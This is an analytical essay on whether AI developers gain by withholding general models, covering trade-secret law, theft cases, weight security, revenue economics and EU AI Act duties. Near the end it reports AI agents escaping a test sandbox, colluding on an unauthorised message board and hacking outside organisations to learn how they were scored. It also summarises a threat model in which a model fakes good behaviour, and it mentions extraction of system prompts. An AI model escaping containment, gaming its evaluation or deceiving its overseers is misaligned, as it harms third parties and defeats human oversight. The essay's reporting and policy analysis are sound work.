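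A developer might do better to argue that the copier lied. The Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, and the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February relied on fraudulent accounts. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, relied partly on deception when it sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional to gain access, then typed requests designed to make the tool reveal its system instructions. If true, that is a much clearer wrong than asking many questions under one's own name. The developer would still have to meet the other half of the test by showing that the instructions were secret enough, which would be difficult if a user could extract them by asking cleverly.

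Breach of the terms of use alone is a less certain basis for a trade-secret claim. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's are similar. Beck Reed Riden calls it an open question whether breaking such a term turns lawful study into improper means. However, in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California held that reverse engineering software in breach of its licence did not by itself amount to misappropriation. European law is more favourable to the developer, because the Directive permits people to study a product only if they have no valid duty to refrain from acquiring the secret. National contract law would determine whether a clause in standard terms creates such a duty.

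The developer can instead sue for breach of contract, which doesn't require proving that anything was secret. However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it doesn't cover a company that trains on answers a third party collected or builds on an open-weight model that someone else distilled. Compensation is also usually limited to the loss the developer can prove, and the loss caused by a competitor becoming stronger is hard to calculate.

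Copyright law may also prevent developers from enforcing contract terms that restrict copying of a model's answers. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims against a company that had collected public posts, partly because X tried to use its terms to control copying that federal copyright law left free. AI developers could face the same objection, since they normally give customers the rights in the answers, and text written wholly by a machine may have no copyright. An older decision, *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), enforced a licence term banning reverse engineering, so the question remains unsettled.

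Whichever claim it brings, the developer has to show what happened in the rival's training process. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts that proof of use will be among the hardest questions in such cases. A defendant can say that it collected the answers only to check its own model. Honest companies do this too, and it leaves much the same record of requests as collecting answers for training. Elon Musk gave a similar explanation when he testified in his lawsuit against Sam Altman. He admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own.

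A company that withholds its general model would find it harder to prove that a copier took its trade secrets than OpenAI or Anthropic would today. The copier would have queried only a narrow product, such as a code scanner or a contract tool, and the company would need to show that the product's answers revealed secrets of the general model. If the product is properly narrow, its answers reveal very few. Keeping the product narrow therefore weakens the legal claim, but it also reduces the company's need for it.

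### Theft and alleged theft at AI companies

The law is more useful against someone who takes files. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train large models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding uploaded the material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was negotiating with one Chinese start-up and founding another. He downloaded it to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. According to the indictment, he had pasted the contents of Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

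Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents didn't meet the definition of a trade secret, as Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported. In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

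Ding could have received ten years for each theft count. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to repay nearly $190,000. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sentence is modest compared with the value of the technology, and it came more than four years after the copying began. The threat of a similar sentence for one employee is unlikely to do much to deter a rival with billions at stake, though it may well deter the employee.

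A trade secret claim is harder to win against the company that hires the employee. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's engineers and encouraged them to bring confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

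xAI tried again, concentrating on a former senior engineer, Xuechen Li. In June Lin dismissed the second version for good. She found no adequate claim that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything about xAI's Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported. Asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, in the account of her ruling in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

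A commentary on the legal analysis site Mondaq places Lin's approach in a line of Californian cases. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel* (2010), a state court held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation. Courts in the region have since refused to infer use from someone's move to a similar job at a competitor. xAI filed its opening brief with the appeal court in August, arguing that Lin set an impossibly high bar, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

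xAI has a point about the difficulty. A company that loses staff seldom knows what they said at their new jobs, and it can't get the new employer's records until its complaint survives a motion to dismiss. But a lower bar would let a large company sue whenever a rival hired several of its people, which would undo much of what California's ban on non-competes is for.

Apple's suit against OpenAI may test the same distinction with more detailed allegations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* reports that Apple sued in July 2026 over hardware secrets. Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, who had worked at Apple for 24 years, told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to "show and tell" sessions during job interviews. If Apple can prove that, it will have shown an act by the new employer itself, which xAI's case lacked.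 OpenAI has said that it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

A third kind of case involves covert recording. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. The Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Executives often discussed research, product plans and dealings with government there. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed.

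Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and not with trade-secret theft or espionage. He has pleaded not guilty. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is set for 20 January 2027 and that OpenAI found no proof that he took source code or customer data. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. A magistrate judge released him in late November on a $1 million bond. On 3 December, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the government was asking to return him to custody.

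Whatever the jury decides, a recorder in that room could have picked up information that protecting the weights would not keep secret, such as which line of research had worked and what the company would train next.

### Guarding the weights and the people

Security makes theft less likely and provides evidence of the "reasonable measures" that trade secret law requires. A company that gives every employee access to its training code and never reviews who downloads it may lose its case before the court considers whether anything was stolen.

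The usual reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. They describe 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to exploiting unknown software flaws, and define five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. They first recommend keeping every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems and letting fewer people access them.

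A company can keep the model's weights secret even if its staff use the model heavily. A researcher who uses the model to write code needs its answers but not its weights. The company can therefore give staff hosted access, much as it would give a customer, and limit access to the weights to a few engineers and machines. It can also require two people to approve any access to the weights.

Size helps the defender too. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, one of its measures was a limit on how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and that the developer caps outgoing traffic at what its honest customers need. A popular assistant that sends out 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, needs 40 gigabytes a day. A narrow product that sends out 100 million tokens needs only 0.4.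 If a thief could somehow use the whole allowance, copying the weights would take:

1,000 ÷ 40 = 25 days

1,000 ÷ 0.4 = 2,500 days, or nearly seven years

These figures are only an illustration, and compressing the file would shorten both times. A thief who walks out with a disk avoids the limit. Still, a company that withholds its general model can set a much tighter limit than one that sells it to everybody.

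Methods need different protection, because they fit in a short document or in someone's memory. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun restricting which staff could discuss sensitive projects, a practice called "information tenting". Employees working on its first reasoning model had to check that a colleague was also inside the tent before talking about it in a shared office. Rules like this limit what any one departing employee can take. They also slow research, because people repeat each other's mistakes and can't help with problems they don't know about. That is a particular drawback for a company that withholds a model mainly to speed up its own research.

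Access logs are useful only if someone reads them in time. Ding finished his main uploads about eight months before he resigned, so a review of his last few weeks at work would have missed them. When an employee leaves, the company should review at least a year of their file copying, cut off their access promptly, collect their devices and have them confirm in writing that no files remain on personal accounts. Confidentiality agreements have to allow for whistleblowing, since the law protects people who report suspected crimes. When hiring, a developer should tell recruits to bring nothing from their old jobs and record that it did so, which would put it in a much better position if their former employer sued.

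### How long industrial secrets have lasted

The best-known evidence on how quickly technology leaks is Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), which used data from 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked more slowly than products. The information spread through staff who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, professional meetings, suppliers and customers, patent applications, and reverse engineering.

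A rival that learns how a product works still has to develop its own version. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981) and found that, on average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. So a firm whose secret leaked after a year could still keep its lead for some time.

Later surveys asked managers how well secrecy works. In 1987 Richard Levin and colleagues published the answers of 650 research managers, who rated methods of protection from 1 to 7. Secrecy averaged 4.3 for processes and 3.6 for products, while being first to market scored above 5 for both. In a 1994 survey of 1,478 American research laboratories, which Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), managers estimated the share of their innovations that each method had protected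 effectively:

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first to market | 53% | 38% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |

European firms likewise tended to value secrecy above patents, as Anthony Arundel found in a 2001 study of up to 2,849 of them.

These surveys help explain why a company might withhold a general model. Once a model is on public sale, customers and rivals can examine it like any other product. A model kept inside the company and used to make other products is closer to a manufacturing process, and Mansfield's firms kept processes secret for longer than products. But the surveys rely on managers' own estimates, and most of the firms made physical goods in the 1980s and 1990s.

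Several things are likely to make AI methods leak faster. The leading developers are few and close together, and they often hire from one another. Their researchers share a technical background, so a brief hint may be enough for them to reproduce a method. Copying software also requires no new factory, which removes some of the delay faced by the imitators Mansfield studied. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in about four months, though possibly with the help of extraction.

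Model weights differ from anything in these surveys. Even with a leaked process, the imitators Mansfield studied needed more work before they could sell anything, but someone who steals a weights file can run the model the same day, given enough computers. If nobody steals it, the file can stay secret indefinitely, because people can't pass it on in conversation. Its value runs out sooner, when a rival trains an equally good model.

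A developer can stay ahead of leaks by replacing its secrets before they spread. If it builds a better model every six months, a method that takes a year to reach rivals will be two generations old when they get it. A withheld model that speeds up research would make it easier to replace secrets this quickly. The courts offer little help on that timescale. xAI sued in September 2025 over secrets that were then current, and eleven months later the appeal court was only beginning to consider its case.

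## Working out whether withholding pays

A developer that tries to replace its secrets faster than they leak has to pay for the research that produces new ones. The leading companies get much of that money from selling access to their general models, and a company that withholds its general model would give up that income.

### Selling a worse version on purpose

Manufacturers have long sold products that they deliberately made worse. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) gives several examples. IBM sold a cheaper laser printer that was its ordinary model with extra instructions to slow it down, and Intel sold a cheaper processor with its mathematics unit switched off. The worse versions were no cheaper to make, but some customers would pay much more than others, and selling a worse version let the companies reach those who would pay less without cutting the full version's price as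 far.

Suppose a bank would pay 100 for a model and a small shop would pay 40. A company with one version does best to charge 100 and sell only to the bank, since charging 40 would bring in just 80 from the two of them. Now it adds a limited version that is worth 50 to the bank and 35 to the shop, and charges 35 for it. The bank could buy the limited version and come out 15 ahead, so the company has to cut the price of the full version to 85. It then earns:

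85 + 35 = 120

The company earns 20 more than before, the bank saves 15, and the shop gets a product at a price it will accept. Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can leave nobody worse off in this way. But the limits have to reduce the product's value to the bank much more than to the shop. If the limited version were worth 90 to the bank, the company could charge no more than 45 for the full version, and would earn more by selling only the full version.

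A company that withholds its general model sells only the limited version. In this example it would charge both customers 35 and earn 70, which is 50 less than it could earn from selling both versions. The theory therefore explains why a company might sell several versions of a model, but not why it would withhold the best one. Withholding it pays only if doing so is worth at least 50 to the company in some other way.

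Claude Fable isn't a damaged good in this sense, because Anthropic charges the same for it as for the less restricted Mythos. Anthropic does sort customers by price, but it does so by offering different models at different prices. Sonnet 5.5 costs a fifth as much per token as Fable 5.1, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies.

### Earning money from what surrounds the model

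David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) explains why inventors often lose out to imitators. Who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the other things customers need with it, such as distribution and servicing, which Teece calls complementary assets. An inventor whose product is hard to copy can profit by licensing it. If the product is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, so the inventor needs to acquire them before imitators arrive.

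Teece's best-known example is the CT scanner. The British company EMI brought it to market in the early 1970s, but hospitals needed training and support for such a complicated machine. Competitors including General Electric, which already sold medical equipment, overtook EMI, which left the business within a decade.

Hosted access resembles licensing, so by Teece's reasoning it works well while the model is hard to match. Once several companies have equally good models, a customer can replace the model more easily than their stored documents, working habits and connections to other software, which favours a developer that owns the application.

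Computing power is also a complementary asset, and Anthropic rents most of its own from competitors. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could give priority to their own AI products when computing power is short, and could learn about Anthropic's business from supplying it. Building applications would not reduce that dependence.

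### Computing power sold to customers

Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, so a software company gives up little by serving one more customer. But an AI model uses chips for every answer, and the developer can't use those chips for research at the same time. The developer should sell an hour of chip time only if the sale brings in more than the research done in that hour would be worth.

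One of Anthropic's biology projects gives a sense of the prices involved. Sacra reports that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours to search biological data, which helped to identify an enzyme system. If Anthropic had sold the same number of tokens at Fable 5's output price, it would have earned:

210 × $50 = $10,500

Researchers are still investigating what the enzymes do, so the result may be worth nothing. But a single good drug candidate would be worth far more than $10,500, and a developer that expected even a few such successes would have reason to keep more chips for itself.

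The company could also rent more chips, but that can be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. A company that relies on short-term capacity could save money by serving fewer customers.

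It is unclear how much of Anthropic's computing power customers use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure. Sacra's figures imply only about $8.9 billion for both together, so the $9.7 billion may include other research costs.

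The long-term contracts make it harder to stop selling. Anthropic has signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70% by value of the main contracts in the original prospectus. Kahn points out that customers, by contrast, can often cut their spending with little or no notice. If Anthropic stopped selling general access, it would free many chips for research but still have to pay for them. A developer with a wealthy parent, such as Google DeepMind, could afford that more easily.

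### What executives, investors and customers expect

Alex Kantrowitz argues in Big Technology that a developer with only a narrow lead might do best to keep its newest model for its own products. His reasoning is similar to Teece's. He expects five to seven developers to share the frontier, including Google, Meta and SpaceX, which he thinks care less about profiting from AI.

Anthropic had its biggest success in applications without withholding a model. Its programming tool, Claude Code, overtook both Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue while Cursor was still an Anthropic customer, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*. Withholding the model would have meant losing Cursor's fees, so it would have paid off only if it raised Anthropic's other profits by more than that.

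Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April 2026 that soon only the companies that build the most powerful models would have access to them, and everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he is well placed to see the problem but also has an interest in raising the alarm. His forecast hasn't come true, since anyone can still buy Fable 5.2. However, both leading companies are holding back stronger models, as Mills reported.

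In a July interview, Sam Altman rejected hoarding and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". His statements are good evidence of OpenAI's public position that month, but they don't bind the company, and OpenAI already restricts who can use its strongest biology model.

By August, researchers and application developers were openly discussing with The Information whether business customers would keep their access to the best models. In 龙's account of that report, some investors had warned application developers that Anthropic might reserve its most advanced technology for its own applications. The two companies don't have to weaken their models on dangerous tasks when they use them in their own applications. Even a filter meant only for safety can therefore give the model developer's security product an advantage over a competitor's that runs on the filtered model.

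Application developers had reasons for suspicion. When Anthropic launched Fable in June, it reduced the model's performance on some AI development work without telling customers. After complaints, it agreed to notify them. It said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries and rival AI developers from using Fable to improve their own models. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners in its Claude Design tool, then added so many features just before launch that the tool competed with them. Figma withdrew, and Anthropic's chief product officer left Figma's board.

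Customers can respond by building their own models, as Harvey and Cursor have begun to do. They can start from an open-weight model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Others can switch suppliers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. Anthropic hadn't withheld anything from Spellbook. If competition alone drives customers away, withholding would probably drive away more, and those that had built their own models might not come back.

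### The revenue at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of the total. Subscriptions made up the other $6.9 billion.

How much of this Anthropic would risk depends on what it withheld. If it stopped selling its models through the API but kept offering its own general assistant, it would lose at most the $26.3 billion, because part of that sum comes from businesses that pay by usage for Anthropic's own applications. If it kept the general model entirely to itself, subscriptions would be at risk too, since subscribers can ask Claude about anything.

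Anthropic could reduce the loss by continuing to sell its older models, but its sales seem to depend on having a model that compares well with competitors' models. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use, though he also mentions customers' problems with Fable's data-retention rules and a possible seasonal dip. Even so, a company that always sold its second-best model would risk a permanent slowdown of this kind.

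Anthropic's five largest customers contributed about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that two customers contributed about a fifth of its revenue in the first half.

Anthropic also doesn't have much profit to give up. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. Still, a sharp fall in sales would quickly cause much larger losses.

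OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it has not published a prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, says people now expect its share sale in 2027. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained its audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified them. They show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Patience reports that by October 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was closer to $50 billion than to the $70 billion the press had reported earlier. (Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so an unusually good month makes it overstate a company's yearly revenue.) ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so OpenAI would have even more reason than Anthropic to keep a general assistant on sale.

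### How soon rivals catch up

A withheld model gives its owner's products an advantage only until competitors can build on something as good. Open-weight models are a useful measure of how long that takes, because any competitor can download one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated their lag by counting the days they took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

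Estimates of the lag vary with the method and the subject. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A company that withheld its general model might therefore do better to start with a security product than with one in a field where competitors follow more closely.

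All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test. A withheld model could be well ahead of any model they can test, which would give its owner's products a longer lead than three months. Withholding might slow competitors that rely on copying a model's answers, though their own research would continue. If the leading companies stopped releasing new models, the measured lag could fall to zero while the real gap grew.

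Open-weight models already limit what developers can charge. Patience argues that open models can set the price without winning much of the market, since customers can threaten to switch. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. Both kinds could do tasks that take a person up to about eight hours, so the closed models were better mainly at longer ones. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the programming and agent tasks that have driven Anthropic's growth.

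Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the same quarter that those models were gaining ground. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue. So far, competition seems to have slowed Anthropic's growth but not reversed it.

### A twelve-month comparison

A simple example shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a developer has a new general model and plans for the next twelve months. If it sells general access, it earns 100 a month until competitors match the model after four months, and 30 a month from then on:

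100 × 4 + 30 × 8 = 640

If it sells only narrow products, it earns less each month, but competitors take longer to match them because they can't study or build on the general model. The products earn 50 a month for nine months and 20 a month afterwards:

50 × 9 + 20 × 3 = 510

Withholding costs the company 130 over the year. To break even, the narrow products would have to earn about 64 a month during the nine months, since (640 − 60) ÷ 9 is about 64. A longer lead alone wouldn't be enough, because a full year without competition at 50 a month would bring in 600, less than the 640 needed to break even.

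In the example so far, withholding more than doubles the company's lead. But a competitor may soon finish an equal model through its own research. If it releases that model after three months, whatever the company does, general access earns 100 × 3 + 30 × 9 = 570 and narrow sales earn 50 × 3 + 20 × 9 = 330. To match general access, the narrow products would need to earn 130 a month for the first three months, compared with 100 a month for general access.

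Withholding looks better if selling access helps competitors a lot. If they could match the model two months after it went on sale, perhaps by copying its answers, general access would earn 500, and narrow products with a nine-month lead would earn slightly more.

| When competitors catch up | General access | Narrow sales | Early monthly narrow sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 months if the model is on sale, 9 if withheld | 640 | 510 | About 64 |
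| After 3 months in either case | 570 | 330 | 130 |
| After 2 months if the model is on sale, 9 if withheld | 500 | 510 | About 49 |

These numbers are illustrative, and some are better supported than others. A lead of three or four months is close to the estimates from Raschka and Mozilla. Nothing comparable supports the nine months, though the lag in cybersecurity comes nearest. The fall from 100 to 30 looks too steep, given how Anthropic's sales have held up. If general access still earned 60 a month after competitors caught up, it would bring in 880 over the year, and narrow products would need to earn about 91 a month to compete.

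The company could also start selling access partway through the year. Once a competitor has released an equal model, general access earns 30 a month and narrow products only 20, so a company that cares only about revenue should switch. Switching then raises the total from withholding to 540 in the first case and 420 in the second. Neither total beats what the company would earn by selling access from the start, but the example suggests that withholding for commercial reasons would probably end soon after a competitor put an equal model on sale.

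### What the example omits

The biggest omission is the value of using the model inside the company. Only the extra value from keeping the model off the market counts in favour of withholding, because a company can sell a model and still use it for its own research. That extra value comes from freeing the chips that customers would otherwise use and from preventing competitors from using the model to improve their own models.

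That extra value doesn't have to be large. In the first case, an advantage of about 11 a month would cover the shortfall of 130. In the second, it would take 20 a month. If the withheld model shortened the work on its successor by even a few weeks, the successor's earlier start might be worth more than that to the company.

Anthropic evidently expects a lot from this kind of research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Rijo reports that Anthropic warns in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Companies have reasons to sound ambitious when they sell shares, but they have less obvious reasons to exaggerate in a risk warning. If Anthropic is right, the extra value of internal use could exceed anything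 in the table. But outsiders have no good way to measure that value, so investors would have to take the company's word that withholding was paying off.

The same 11 a month could come from other sources. The example counts revenue, not profit, and general access probably uses more chips than a few narrow products do. The company could also keep selling its older general model, though open-weight competitors would hold down the price.

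Other omissions make withholding look better than it is. A law product, a security product and a drug-discovery business each need their own specialists and sales staff, whereas one API serves customers in every field. Customers who leave may not return when the company resumes general sales. If competition authorities object, the legal costs could be large. The company would also learn less about where its general model fails, because it would no longer see how millions of people use it.

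A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous may reasonably accept a lower total. Withholding it for a year costs the company 130, or 240 if a competitor releases an equal model after three months. After that release, withholding also prevents less harm, because customers can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere.

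## Meeting legal duties for a model used inside the company

A developer that keeps a model off the market still has legal duties for it. Most AI laws impose their heaviest duties when a model is released, so a company that sells only narrow derivatives can avoid some of them. Which ones it avoids depends on where it operates and how the general model contributes to the product.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

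In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during a cybersecurity test, some of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped from the test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR investigated, and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

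Anthropic has disclosed a similar episode. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that both companies' incidents happened before the models went on sale in the EU.

No customer took part in either incident, so filters, customer vetting and a narrow interface would not have prevented them. A hacking test is riskier than most internal uses, but a company that keeps its best model for research will run many such tests. It will also let the model write code and start experiments with much less supervision than customer requests get.

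Ordinary law covers this kind of harm whether or not the model is for sale. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The state of California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Newer AI laws are meant to make developers look for the danger earlier, before there is damage to sue over.

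### Whether a wide gap is dangerous

A broader argument for regulating internal use is that when a company's own models are far ahead of the ones it sells, a safety check at release may come too late. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen. A company uses a model for AI research, the model helps to build a more capable successor, and the company eventually releases that successor. If the successor has goals that nobody intended, it acquired them during the research. By the time anyone tests it for release, it may be capable enough to fake good behaviour, or the company may depend on it too heavily to stop using it.

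A wide gap also leaves fewer people in control of the most powerful models. Officials and outside researchers have less time to react to new abilities and less chance to use them for defence or safety research. The post recommends that a company delay release only if it also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it even suggests releasing them before the company uses them for its own research.

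Pistillo cites a METR report which found that in February and March 2026 companies' internal models were on average only about two months ahead of public ones. If a company never released its general model, that gap could keep growing.

One objection to release is that criminals could use the model too. AI Futures Notes accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over the following years is uncertain, because defenders would also go without the model and society would be less prepared for a sudden jump in what the public can use. Another objection is that release speeds up rivals' research, which the post calls plausibly the biggest drawback. The post still tentatively favors release and suggests that filters on AI research requests could reduce this problem.

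The case for regulators examining companies' internal research is stronger than the case for releasing the models. If the important risks arise during that research, regulators need to know about it whatever the company sells. They would learn about it only indirectly from a release, since the public would get a version with filters while staff used one without. But outsiders learn even less from narrow products. People who use a code scanner learn that it finds bugs, and have no way to discover that the model behind it can also run an AI laboratory's experiments.

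AI Futures Notes also raises the concern that existing laws widen the gap, because they impose more conditions on release than on internal use. Whether that is true of the EU's law depends on what counts as a release.

### When the EU counts a model as on the market

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the market, meaning it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. The provider must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, as it does for frontier models. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

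Recital 97 matters most for a withheld model. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* has four relevant parts:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own AI system, and sells that system or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties don't apply to a developer's own model in purely internal processes, provided that those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.
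- Models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- Models that a developer has used only for research, development and prototyping, before placing them on the market, fall outside the definition.

The exemption for internal processes doesn't cover processes that are essential for a product or service. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that uses a model for such processes places it on the market, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

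**The general model runs inside the product.** If Anthropic stopped selling Fable and offered Mythos to Europeans only through Claude Security, it would still be selling its own system with its own model built in. It would clearly owe all the duties for Mythos, even if customers could ask the model only about code.

**The general model only trained the product.** In this case, the developer has to check which rules apply to each of the two models. The narrow one may escape the rules for general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists speech transcription and image upscaling as tasks too narrow to make a model general-purpose. A contract-law model is a harder case because the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. A developer that wanted the exemption would need good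 evidence that its model is narrow, such as tests after retraining.

A regulator could argue that the general model was essential to the product because the product would not exist without the model's answers. The developer could reply that training happened once, and that it could now delete the general model and still serve customers. The phrase in the guidelines is "essential for providing" a product, which may not mean the same as essential for creating one. Both readings are arguable, and no court has chosen between them.

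How the developer made the narrow model may also matter. Freshfields reports that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large training run onwards, unless another company changes it significantly. On that view, a narrow model tuned or pruned from the developer's general model might count as a version of it, in which case selling the narrow model would put the general model on the market. A student model trained from random weights would more plausibly count as separate, so starting afresh could have a legal advantage as well as being the more reliable way to leave unwanted abilities behind.

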